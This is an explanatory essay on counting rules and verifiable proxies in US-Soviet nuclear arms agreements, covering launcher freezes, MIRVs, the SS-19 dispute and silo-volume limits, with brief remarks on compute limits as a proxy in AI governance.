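# Counting rules and verifiable proxies in arms limitation agreements, from missile launchers to AI compute

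## What a counting rule does

A counting rule is a provision in an arms agreement that sets which items count towards a limit and how much each counts for. These rules matter most when the parties cannot see the thing they want to limit. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, wanted to limit the nuclear warheads that each could fire at the other. But warheads are small, they sit under covers, and a state can store them in any guarded bunker. From 1972 onwards, most of the two countries' agreements therefore limited larger objects, namely silos, submarine tubes, missiles and bombers. These objects were proxies, which are observable items that an agreement limits in place of its real target. The counting rule sets how much of that target each proxy counts for. Some researchers now propose limiting chips or computing power as proxies for dangerous capability in artificial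 intelligence.

### One missile in a closed silo

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, is a land-based missile that can fly more than 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. The two governments set this threshold in SALT II, their 1979 treaty, whose text is in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. A submarine-launched ballistic missile, or SLBM, is fired from a tube in a submarine's hull. A launcher is the silo, the tube or, for a mobile missile, the vehicle that carries and fires it. Missiles and heavy bombers are both called delivery vehicles.

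A missile's warhead sits inside a re-entry vehicle, a cone-shaped shell that protects it from heat on the way back through the atmosphere. Each shell holds one warhead, so an inspector can count the warheads by counting the shells. Some missiles carry several shells, called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), and can send each to a separate target. How many a missile could carry depends heavily on its throw-weight, which the SALT II negotiators defined as the combined weight of the re-entry vehicles, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and the decoys or other aids for getting past defences.

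An American satellite can photograph the closed lid of a silo built for the Soviet SS-18, the heaviest missile in either arsenal, but the picture doesn't show whether a missile is inside or how many warheads it carries. To find out, an American inspector would need the Soviet crew to open the silo and the missile's nose cone, which would show Moscow's main rival the front end of its most powerful weapon. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe this as the basic trade-off in monitoring: the openness that reassures one side about compliance can also reveal weaknesses for that side to exploit.

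The negotiators of the 1991 START treaty (START I) handled closed silos by presuming what was inside. Under Article III (U.S. State Department, *START Treaty*), each deployed launcher "shall be considered to contain" one missile, and each missile counts for the number of warheads listed for its type in a shared database. Assigning a fixed number regardless of what each missile actually carries is called attribution. Each SS-18 counted as ten warheads, consistent with the treaty's ceilings of 154 heavy ICBMs and 1,540 warheads on them. An analyst in Washington could calculate the treaty's figure for SS-18 warheads by counting the silos and multiplying by ten, without anyone opening a silo.

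START counted a silo as holding a missile with its full attributed load even when everybody knew the silo was empty. The United States had removed Peacekeeper missiles from 50 silos by 2005 and Minuteman III missiles from another 50 by 2008, but it never destroyed the silos, so all hundred still counted, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The New START Treaty* (2022). A silo left the count only after its owner had dug it out to a depth of at least eight metres or blown it up to a depth of at least six. This requirement made sense because an empty silo looks the same from above as a full one, and its owner can refill it.

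An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic that AI systems run on, such as Nvidia's H100. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. The number of FLOP measures the size of a computation, and FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip or cluster. Compute means computing power. A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model, and inference is running the finished model to get answers. When Lamberth and Scharre surveyed the field in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* in 2023, training a leading model already took thousands of chips running for weeks, while a single use of a trained model took far less computation.

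### From the concern to the check

The silo can also illustrate the steps a drafter must take, in order, to turn a worry into an enforceable limit.

1. Name the quantity of concern. Here it is the number of warheads that the Soviet Union could land on the United States.
2. Choose a proxy, in this case the silo.
3. Define the proxy. A hole in the ground became a START silo when the builders had finished digging and pouring the concrete, or twelve months after digging began if that came sooner.
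4. Write the counting rule. One SS-18 silo counts as one delivery vehicle and ten warheads.
5. Set the numerical limit. START allowed each side 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 attributed warheads, with lower ceilings inside those totals for heavy and mobile missiles.
6. Provide a check, such as satellites, exchanges of data, notifications and inspections.

The 2002 Moscow Treaty set a limit without a counting rule. It required each side to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads by the last day of 2012, but it neither defined a strategic warhead nor said how to count one. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States counted the warheads on its deployed missiles and the weapons stored near bombers at their bases, while Russia left out bomber weapons, arguing that none was actually on a bomber. The two governments could therefore honestly report totals that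 measured different things. The difference never had to be resolved, because New START replaced the Moscow Treaty in February 2011, almost two years before the only date on which the limit was due to apply.

SALT II, by contrast, had pages of definitions and a baseline that both sides signed. The agreed data for November 1978, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, list 1,054 American ICBM launchers, 656 submarine launchers and 574 heavy bombers, or 2,284 in all. The Soviet figures were 1,398, 950 and 156, or 2,504. The ceiling was 2,400 and due to fall to 2,250, so the Soviet Union would have to give up 254 launchers or bombers and the United States 34. Neither government could have calculated these cuts from a limit on warheads, because neither could count the other's warheads.

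### Gaming and cheating

A state can cheat on a limit by breaking it, usually in secret, for example by digging an undeclared silo or keeping missiles at a site missing from the shared list. It can also game the limit by following its wording while defeating its purpose, and it can do so openly. Before the First World War, the European powers had outlawed poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles. At the Second Battle of Ypres in 1915, German troops released chlorine from canisters, which the wording technically allowed, as Lamberth and Scharre point out.

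Limits on launchers invite a similar manoeuvre. If a treaty counts only silos, a state can store spare missiles beside each one and fire several from the same silo. To prevent this, the SALT II negotiators barred systems for rapid reloading and limited the missiles kept at each launch site to normal needs, which they defined as one per launcher. They also capped any increase in a silo's internal volume at 32 per cent, because a larger silo can hold a larger missile.

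The same treaty had general bans on both kinds of conduct. Article XV forbade deliberate concealment that impeded verification, and in Article XII each party undertook not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". Satellites could detect concealment, such as a new cover. The ban on circumvention is much harder to apply because the accused party has by definition done something the specific rules permit, so the two sides must argue about what those rules were for. Ambiguous cases went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body in which neither side could outvote the other. Drafters who can foresee a particular trick do better to ban it explicitly, as the negotiators did with reloading.

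Inspections help against cheating but do little against gaming, because a state that games a limit can declare every item accurately and willingly let inspectors in. The problem is then the choice of proxy, the definition or the counting rule, and only changing one of those will fix it.

### Four tests for a proxy

Whether an item will serve as a proxy depends on whether the other side can see it, whether the parties can define it, how closely it tracks the capability they want to limit, and how cheaply a state can build that capability without it.

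Historically, the first requirement for a counted item was that the other side could see it. The *Interim Agreement* (Federation of American Scientists, 1972), the first limit on US and Soviet long-range missiles, had no inspections. Each side relied on its own "national technical means", which were satellites and other instruments operated from outside the other's territory, and promised not to interfere with the other's. Silos can be counted this way, but warheads and software cannot. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one of the same model, and that a state could change the program after the inspectors left.

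Much of SALT II consists of definitions. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft as tankers, but the Myasishchev was also a heavy bomber. Moscow agreed to alter all 31 within six months of the treaty's entry into force, so that visible features would show they could not serve as bombers. The parties also agreed in writing not to count 177 disused American launchers for the old Atlas and Titan I missiles. They treated a modified missile as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than five per cent, or if the number of stages or type of fuel changed. These lines are somewhat arbitrary, but both parties need to draw them in the same place and be able to tell from outside which side of a line an object falls on.

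Launcher counts are a poor measure of warheads. A silo may hold one warhead or ten, so a freeze on silos leaves a state free to multiply its warheads, as both the United States and the Soviet Union did after 1972. Bomber counts are worse. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although one can carry 16 to 20 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026). An imprecise proxy can still be useful if the gap between the count and the actual number of weapons is known and roughly equal on the two sides. It becomes dangerous when one side can widen that gap faster than the other.

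Cost is the least obvious of the four tests. Silos and submarines take years and a great deal of money to build, so an extra one is hard to hide. SALT II's rules on reloading and silo volume were meant to close off cheaper routes to the same firepower. Digital limits are weaker on this test because updating software is far quicker than building another missile. A limit on the compute behind an AI model has a related problem. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagines a rule requiring an independent auditor's approval for any training run above a high compute threshold, and adds that the threshold would have to move as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

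A counting rule that tracks the underlying concern more closely tends to be harder to verify. Counting the re-entry vehicles on a missile tracks the concern far better than counting silos, but satellites cannot do it. Under New START, inspectors had to visit the base, where they picked one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles under covers that hid their design. Silos can be counted from satellite photographs, but the count does not show what is in them. Much of the history of these treaties consists of moves back and forth between rules that are easier to verify and rules that track the concern more closely.

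### Five agreements

The table sets out the main agreements on long-range nuclear forces. It omits START II, signed in 1993, which never entered into force.

| Agreement | What it limited | Warhead count | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | No new fixed ICBM launchers; at most 710 American and 950 Soviet submarine launchers | None | Yes, from October 1972, for a five-year term |
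| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles, falling to 2,250; at most 1,320 of them with MIRVs or long-range cruise missiles | No total; a maximum number of re-entry vehicles per missile | Never |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 delivery vehicles; 6,000 warheads; 3,600 tonnes of throw-weight | A fixed number for each type of missile or category of bomber | Yes, 1994 to 2009 |
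| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads | Each side's own definition | Yes, 2003 to 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 1,550 warheads; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | Re-entry vehicles actually on each deployed missile; one per bomber | Yes, 2011 to 2026 |

An SS-18 in its silo would have counted differently under each agreement. The 1972 agreement would have counted it as one launcher in a frozen total. SALT II would have counted it as one launcher and also as one MIRVed launcher, because the Soviet Union had tested that type with MIRVs. START counted it as one delivery vehicle, ten warheads and a share of the throw-weight. The Moscow Treaty's limit did not include the silo. Under New START (text in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*), it counted as one deployed missile, one launcher and however many re-entry vehicles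 Russia had put on it. If Russia had removed the missile, the silo would still have counted toward the limit of 800 launchers, but it would have added no warheads to the count.

Comparisons between treaties therefore need care. The State Department's *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* correctly calculates that the 2010 limit of 1,550 warheads is 74 per cent below START's limit of 6,000. But START's limit applied to attributed warheads, while New START's applied mostly to actual ones. An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles generally counted as ten warheads under START and as one under New START, so its contribution to the total could fall by nine-tenths without anyone removing a weapon.

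## Choosing what to limit: missile launchers in 1972

The Interim Agreement had the simplest counting rule of the five agreements. Each launcher counted as one, whatever it held. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, along with a treaty limiting anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads. Both documents came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which opened in November 1969, and historians usually call the pair SALT I. Over the following years, both countries added thousands of warheads to the launchers the agreement let them keep. Critics have blamed the agreement for this, and whether they are right depends partly on why the negotiators chose to limit launchers but not MIRVs.

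### Why launchers

Opening a missile's nose cone once would not have been enough to count its warheads. Herbert Scoville, a former CIA assistant director for science and intelligence, told a Senate subcommittee that a crew can replace one large warhead with several small ones without changing the outside of the missile (quoted in Potter, *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, 1977). An inspector would therefore have to arrive before the crew could switch the warheads back. Scoville thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly refuse such inspections, and he doubted that the United States would accept them either.

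Satellites could count submarines as well as silos by photographing them in a shipyard or in port. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) identifies satellite imaging as the means of checking the agreement.

Washington was also worried about launchers. According to figures Potter cites from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, the Soviet Union went from 90 ICBMs in 1963 to 1,527 in mid-1972, and from 107 submarine missiles to 500. The American totals had stayed at 1,054 and 656 since 1967. A freeze would therefore stop a Soviet programme and require the United States to give up very little. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American defence of the agreement, acknowledges that the United States had no active submarine-missile programme when the talks began, apart from putting MIRVs on Poseidon,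 its newest submarine missile, and could not have launched a new type of submarine before 1978 or 1979. Soviet shipyards were meanwhile building eight or nine submarines a year.

Moscow mainly wanted to limit missile defences. In December 1970 it formally proposed an agreement on ABM systems alone, with limits on offensive weapons to follow later, according to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press). That would have let the Soviet missile programme continue in the meantime. Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016) describes the compromise of spring 1971, in which Washington accepted a separate ABM treaty and Moscow accepted some constraints on offensive weapons in return. Those constraints took the form of the launcher freeze.

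### The ceilings

The agreement bars each side from starting new fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972 but sets no number, so each side's total was whatever it had built or begun by then. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the usual figures of 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet figure was an American estimate, which may be why Kieninger gives 1,607.

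A protocol to the agreement sets numbers for submarines. Each side could go above its existing total only by scrapping an equal number of older launchers, on land or at sea.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, built or begun | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, existing total | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |
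| All missile launchers, before any exchange | 1,710 | 2,358 |

*SALT II*, a chapter in the OSD Historical Office's history of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, mistakenly gives the American ceiling as 744 submarine launchers on 44 submarines. The protocol sets it at 710 launchers.

Every extra submarine launcher replaced an older launcher, so the exchange could not raise a side's total. Neither side could start a new silo to replace a submarine tube. The Soviet Union used the exchange heavily, and by the SALT II count of November 1978 it had given up about 220 launchers on land and added 210 at sea. The American totals had not changed.

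The agreement did not limit bombers, of which the United States had 455 in mid-1972 and the Soviet Union 140. According to the OSD Historical Office, the United States officially justified accepting higher Soviet ceilings by its lead in warheads, MIRV technology and accuracy. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, made this case in a June 1972 letter to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, writing that the 1,710 American missiles carried about 5,900 warheads, against about 3,700 on the Soviet side. But the public could see the launcher totals, which put the United States behind by 648. Marshall Wright, who handled relations with Congress, predicted just before the signing that most Americans would ask "if we needed a program, why the hell didn't we have one".

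### The MIRV ban that failed

Nobody could count the MIRVs on deployed missiles from outside, but Kieninger reports that officials expected satellites or radar to be able to monitor a halt to flight testing. In a test, a MIRVed missile releases its re-entry vehicles one after another on separate paths. A government is unlikely to rely on a complex weapon that it has never flown, so a test ban could have served as a proxy for a ban on MIRVs, but only if it took effect before either side had finished testing. The United States flew its first MIRV test on 16 August 1968. By June 1969 it had carried out seven tests on Minuteman missiles and planned 21 more in the following twelve months.

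Senator Edward Brooke called for a moratorium on MIRV tests in April 1969. Two months later Gerard Smith, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and was about to lead the American delegation, proposed a wider plan to Nixon called "Stop Where We Are". It would have frozen ICBM launchers and banned both MIRVs and ABM systems. His agency had calculated that without such limits the Soviet Union could aim 3,200 accurate warheads at the Minuteman silos by putting eight on each of 400 heavy SS-9 missiles. Smith warned that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary without the protections of a treaty. Nixon forbade Smith to offer the plan to the Soviet delegation.

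A ban on MIRVs remained an option on paper. Nixon's directive of March 1970, published by the Office of the Historian as *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*, ordered four negotiating packages, only one of which banned MIRVs. The two delegations exchanged proposals in Vienna that April.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
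| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

Each side's proposal allowed the activity that side needed. The United States was well into its tests and could have built MIRVs for storage, while the Soviet Union had not begun testing and wanted to catch up. The Soviet draft allowed the one activity that each side could monitor from a distance and banned two that neither could. The American draft banned testing, but the United States also demanded inspections that Moscow had always refused.

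Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger designed the American offer to be rejected, so that they could satisfy a Congress that wanted a ban and still deploy MIRVs. The documents provide good evidence for this. Nixon had told Kissinger in October 1969 that MIRVs were the one issue "we really want to hold the line on". John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, complained to Nixon that the offer could be called unreasonable. His committee and Kissinger's own scientific advisers both thought that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors.

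It is harder to tell whether Moscow would have accepted a better offer. In May 1970 Smith asked for instructions that would let him explore changes to the American position, according to the notes in the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. A member of the delegation later told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that Washington refused even to let them add a ban on production, without which the offer was plainly unacceptable. He said senior Soviet officials had told him they believed their government would have agreed to a test ban, even though it would have left the United States with a tested MIRV and the Soviet Union without one. Kissinger believed the Soviet government would not have agreed. The officials were giving their opinion of what their leaders would do, and the only formal Soviet proposal had allowed testing, but the White House chose not to make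 an offer that would have tested that opinion.

The United States completed its MIRV tests in the summer of 1970, after which a test ban would have held back only the Soviet Union. Minuteman III missiles with MIRVs entered service that year and Poseidon in 1971. A complete ban was still possible in principle, but verifying it would now have required the inspections that Scoville described. The ABM Treaty then removed one of the main public arguments for MIRVs, that they would overwhelm Soviet defences. "We did not really consider giving them up," the physicist Richard Garwin recalled in a passage quoted in *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the American decisions.

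### Warheads under the launcher limit

According to the data the two governments agreed on for SALT II, the United States had 550 launchers for ICBMs with MIRVs and 496 for submarine missiles with MIRVs in November 1978. A Minuteman III carried three warheads, and *The Origin of MIRV* describes the Poseidon load as ten.

- 550 Minuteman III × 3 = 1,650 warheads
- 496 Poseidon × 10 = 4,960 warheads
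- 1,046 launchers, 6,610 warheads

With one warhead each, the same launchers would have carried 1,046 warheads. The calculation assumes ten warheads on every Poseidon, though actual loads varied. *The Origin of MIRV* puts the submarine force at over 5,000 warheads, which is consistent with the calculation because the 160 submarine launchers without MIRVs held at least one warhead each. All this growth was legal, and none of it changed the agreement's launcher count.

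The Soviet Union began deployment in 1974, and Kieninger reports that its land-based force then grew by about 500 warheads a year. Some American intelligence projections put that force at 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s, which was far too high. The September 1990 data annexed to START I attributed 9,416 warheads to Soviet land-based and submarine missiles combined, and 8,210 to American ones.

Compared with Haig's figures for 1972, these suggest that the number of Soviet missile warheads grew to about two and a half times its earlier level, while the American number rose by about two-fifths. The comparison is rough because START's numbers were attributed ones and Haig was defending the agreement to a sceptical politician. His 5,900 may also include warheads that the United States had yet to install, since it was far from finishing its conversion to MIRVs in June 1972. Still, the direction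 of change is clear enough. The United States led in warheads when it accepted the launcher limit, but it had fallen behind in missile warheads by 1990.

### Did the limit cause the MIRVs?

The American MIRV programme predated the agreement, so the agreement could not have caused it. *The Origin of MIRV* traces the decisions to the early 1960s. In March 1964 the Pentagon authorised development of the Mark 12, the re-entry vehicle that the MIRVed Minuteman would use. That November it told the Navy to design its next submarine missile for MIRVs. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, later testified that planners in 1961 and 1962 had found more targets than they had Minuteman missiles, and that splitting the payload was a way to cover them all.

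An American budget limit on launchers did play a part in the adoption of MIRVs. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, was resisting the Joint Chiefs' demands for many more ICBMs, and MIRVs let him hold down the number of launchers while still being able to hit more targets. Capping launchers, whether by treaty or by budget, raises the value of putting more warheads on each one, so the incentive that critics attribute to the 1972 agreement already existed in the Pentagon's budget process.

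The Soviet MIRV programme also had earlier roots. The CIA saw the first signs of it in June 1969, and Soviet flight tests began in the summer of 1973. *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason 2016) includes two explanations that have little to do with the launcher freeze. Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin argue that Moscow was mainly trying to match the American lead, and that restraint in the late 1960s and early 1970s would have made the rivalry much less dangerous. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long reply for the American side that, without MIRVs, allies and adversaries would have seen the balance tilt towards Moscow. Arbatov and Dvorkin also argue that MIRVs wrecked arms limitation, which is the reverse of the critics' charge.

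Kieninger argues that the freeze pushed the Nixon administration to spend more on strategic weapons. But Nixon had told his defence chiefs in August 1971 that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves", so he might well have spent the money anyway.

The launcher limit's effect on the vulnerability of silos is easier to trace. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If every missile carries a single warhead, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one. If each of the attacker's missiles carries ten warheads, one missile can destroy five silos, and if each silo holds a missile with three warheads, the victim loses fifteen warheads. The limit fixed the number of silos an attacker had to hit but let the number of warheads available to hit them grow. It also ruled out the simplest response, digging more silos. The OSD Historical Office describes the result as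 a premium on striking first.

Potter thought this danger overstated. Even if an attack destroyed most silos, the submarines would survive, and MIRVs gave them more warheads to retaliate with. By 1975 submarine missiles made up 31 per cent of each side's missiles and bombers. Defence Secretary James Schlesinger said in 1974 that even after a devastating attack the United States could still kill more than 30 per cent of the Soviet population. On this view, MIRVs did the most harm in silos, and the agreement's exchange rule helped because it let the Soviet Union replace old silos with submarine tubes but not the reverse.

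The best defence of the freeze is that the Soviet Union was still building launchers. *Special SALT BriefNotes* projected 80 to 85 modern Soviet submarines with more than 1,000 missiles within five years. Added to the 1,618 land-based launchers, that would have made over 2,600, at least 260 more than the agreement allowed. According to the notes, part of this gain was uncertain: "Perhaps the Soviets did not intend to go above present numbers" of ICBMs. The submarine projection deserves more weight because it was based on what shipyards were producing. MIRVs also made the freeze more valuable in one respect, because each launcher the Soviet Union did not build could have carried several warheads instead of one. Without a cap on launchers, a later limit on warheads per missile could not have capped the total number of warheads.

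Kissinger had told senators in June 1972 that the American lead in warheads would last through the agreement's five years even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. Within a year he was trying to prevent that deployment. In the spring of 1973 his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* gave Nixon several options for limiting MIRVs. One would have stopped them on both sides and required the United States to give up its planned Trident missile. Another would have kept them off Soviet ICBMs and preserved the American advantage. Kissinger proposed a version of the latter to Brezhnev in May, and Brezhnev flatly rejected it. In private Kissinger called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed at Vladivostok on an equal ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed launchers, 274 more than the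 United States had even in 1978.

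## Defining the limited item: heavy missiles and the SS-19

The Interim Agreement's launcher count did not depend on missile size, so its negotiators added a separate rule on size. Article II, in the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, bound each side "not to convert land-based launchers for light ICBMs" into launchers for heavy ones. The Americans had in mind the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile of 1972 and, according to the OSD Historical Office, the only one that could threaten the Minuteman silos. According to a narrative of the agreement reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the rule was meant to stop the Soviet Union from replacing older missiles with ones like the SS-9. The Soviet Union had 313 silos for heavy missiles and more than 900 for the SS-11, its main light missile. Converting the SS-11 silos could have quadrupled its heavy force without adding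 to the launcher count.

The agreement did not say what made a missile heavy.

### Agreed, understood and merely stated

The two delegations attached statements of differing force to the agreement. Both heads of delegation initialled a statement that the dimensions of silos would "not be significantly increased" during modernisation. On the day of signing, Gerard Smith, the American negotiator, added that "significantly" meant no more than 10 to 15 per cent of present dimensions. His Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, replied that the Soviet side understood it the same way.

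Smith's delegation said it regretted that the Soviet side would not agree on a definition of a heavy missile. It then announced that the United States would treat as heavy "any ICBM having a volume significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM" then operational on either side. According to a State Department report printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the Soviet delegation maintained throughout the talks that the agreement did not need a common definition, and it made clear that it did not accept the American one.

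A unilateral statement of this kind records one party's view and can serve as a warning, but it does not bind a state that has rejected it. The American delegation took the same view when the positions were reversed. On 17 May Semenov declared that if America's NATO allies built more missile submarines, the Soviet Union would have the right to build more too. Smith replied that the United States did not accept the reasoning, and both men repeated their positions on 26 May. The American statement was made that same day, so Washington could hardly hold Moscow to it while refusing to be bound by the Soviet one.

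Soviet conduct was closer to what the Americans asked for in a third unilateral statement. The Americans had dropped their demand for a ban on mobile ICBM launchers but said that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. In 1979 the State Department did not believe the Soviet Union had deployed any, though it is unclear whether the American warning influenced this.

### A larger missile in the same silos

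The SS-19 began replacing the SS-11 in the mid-1970s. The volumes in the table come from *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The warhead and deployment figures come from Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), which draws on Soviet archives. The throw-weights are those the two governments later declared in data annexed to START I.

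| | SS-11 | SS-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 69 cubic metres | About 100 cubic metres |
| Throw-weight | 1,200 kg | 4,350 kg |
| Warheads | One, or three that could not strike separate targets | Six that could |
| Deployed in 1972 | 955 | 0 |
| Deployed in 1978 | 750 | 170 |
| Deployed in 1984 | 520, of which 100 had no warheads | 360 |

The SS-19's volume was about 45 per cent greater than the SS-11's, but its throw-weight was more than three and a half times as great. The comparison is approximate because the throw-weights are for the versions in service in 1990. Still, the American definition, which used volume, would have classed the SS-19 as a heavy missile, although the difference in volume greatly understated how much more it could carry.

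Podvig dates the start of the SS-19's development to 1970. When the Soviet delegation declined to define "heavy" in May 1972, Soviet engineers had therefore been working for about two years on a missile that the American definition would have ruled out. This supports the critics' suspicion that the vagueness suited Soviet plans, but it does not prove why the delegation refused.

### Was it a violation?

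According to the Heritage Foundation, the United States had told the Soviet side that it would regard any missile above 70 cubic metres as heavy. The SS-19 was far larger. Critics argued that a silo converted from the SS-11 to the SS-19 had therefore become a launcher for a heavy missile, which Article II forbade.

The first step of this argument depends on a definition that only one side had accepted, though the other steps follow from the agreement. The study itself concluded that the new Soviet missiles violated the spirit of the agreement as Americans understood it but complied with its letter. It also reported that American intelligence had found no silo enlarged beyond the 10 to 15 per cent limit. Colin Gray, a defence analyst whom the study quotes, wrote that the Soviet Union was violating only "a unilateral American understanding" of what counted as a light missile.

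The American government also concluded that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement. It raised the missile with the Soviet side in early 1975, and the two governments discussed it in the Standing Consultative Commission before moving the question to the SALT II talks. The State Department's 1979 report describes the missile's size as "not a violation" and says Washington had raised it to stress the importance of the distinction between light and heavy missiles. The Carter administration had a motive to play down Soviet misconduct, because it was trying to win Senate approval for SALT II. But the finding follows from the agreement's text, and critics with the opposite motive did not dispute it. The Soviet Union had exploited the rule without breaking it, and the two governments did not disagree about which missiles were in the silos.

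### Fifteen per cent of what?

The silo rule was supposed to limit missile size even without a definition of "heavy". A paper circulated in NATO describes silo size as the one important constraint the agreement placed on the quality of missiles or launchers. The two sides had agreed on a numerical limit for silo size but not on how to apply it.

A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume is proportional to its depth and to the square of its diameter. Suppose a government enlarges a silo by the full 15 per cent.

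| Dimension enlarged by 15 per cent | Calculation | Increase in volume |
|---|---|---|
| Depth only | 1.15 | 15 per cent |
| Diameter only | 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.32 | 32 per cent |
| Depth and diameter | 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.52 | 52 per cent |

At 10 per cent, the volume increases would be 10, 21 and 33 per cent. The agreed sentence could therefore permit an increase in volume of anywhere from 10 to about 50 per cent.

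Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation, told senators in 1972 that the negotiations made the intended meaning clear. A side could add up to 15 per cent to one dimension, or possibly divide the increase between the two, but could not add 15 per cent to both. The Americans may well have intended this, but Smith's agreed wording referred to "the present dimensions" of silos, in the plural, and a government that wanted to add 15 per cent to both could have used the text to defend doing so.

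The readings matter for the SS-19 because it was 45 per cent larger than the SS-11, which it replaced. Compared with the SS-11 in the old silo, it would have taken up a slightly smaller share of the space in a silo 52 per cent larger, a share about a tenth greater in one 32 per cent larger, and about a quarter greater in one 15 per cent larger. The narrowest reading would have kept the SS-19 out only if the old silos had too little spare room. American policymakers wrongly assumed, according to the Heritage Foundation, that engineers could not fit a much larger missile into an SS-11 silo.

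Gray pointed out that the rule also did not account for cold launch, in which compressed gas pushes the missile out of the silo. He estimated that this method could increase the usable diameter by up to half. The SS-19 did not need it, because its engines fired inside the silo in the usual way. A silo's walls limit the size of the missile inside, but how close a designer can get to that limit depends on engineering choices the rule did not cover.

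SALT II replaced the percentage limit on "dimensions" with one on volume. Article IV, in the text published by the American Presidency Project, capped the increase at 32 per cent and let each side widen the silo, deepen it or do both. An attached understanding, which appears in the full treaty text with its agreed statements, limited each dimension to the growth that would produce the full 32 per cent by itself, which is just under 15 per cent for diameter and 32 per cent for depth. The rule was looser on depth than Nitze's reading, but it ruled out the 52 per cent increase.

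The negotiators also agreed to measure the increase from the silo's size on 26 May 1972, or on the date it became operational if that was later. Otherwise a state could have enlarged a silo by 32 per cent and then enlarged the result by another 32 per cent, for a total increase of 74 per cent.

### Heavy means heavier than the heaviest light missile

The two governments took longer to agree on a definition of "heavy". An American paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) still lists the definition as unresolved in November 1975. The State Department reported an agreed definition in February 1978, and the leaders signed it in June 1979.

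SALT II defines a heavy ICBM as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed when the treaty was signed. Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile at launch. Taken alone, the definition is circular, because identifying the heaviest light missile requires knowing which missiles are light. The negotiators avoided this problem by listing the SS-17 and SS-19 as light and the SS-18, the successor to the SS-9, as heavy. They identified the SS-19 as the heaviest light missile, so any missile that exceeded it in either weight would be heavy.

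In 1972 the United States tried to set the limit for heavy missiles just above the size of the SS-11. In 1979 it accepted a limit set at the size of the SS-19, the missile it had complained about. By then, according to Podvig, the Soviet Union had deployed 210 SS-19s. It did not have to remove any of them for being too large, and it could put more into SS-11 silos. The United States probably could not have avoided this concession, because the Soviet Union had no reason to accept a definition that would ban a missile already in its silos, and the two sides had never agreed on a text that the United States could use to demand one.

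In return, Washington got a measurable basis for the ban on converting light launchers. The treaty also prohibited any missile heavier than the SS-18 and applied the SS-19's weights as a ceiling for submarine missiles. The definition gave American designers room as well, because SALT II let each side develop one new type of light ICBM, which could be as heavy as the SS-19. The 550 Minuteman III missiles in the American plan had a combined throw-weight of 1.3 million pounds, according to the OSD Historical Office, or about 1,070 kg each, roughly a quarter of the SS-19's. The Peacekeeper, which the United States deployed in the 1980s, had a throw-weight of 3,950 kg in the START I data, just below the limit.

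The definition left the two sides unequal in modern heavy missiles, meaning types first deployed in 1964 or later. The Soviet Union kept the ones it had. The United States had none, and the treaty barred it from building silos for them or converting its existing silos to hold them. In 1973 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for an equal right to 313 heavy missiles.

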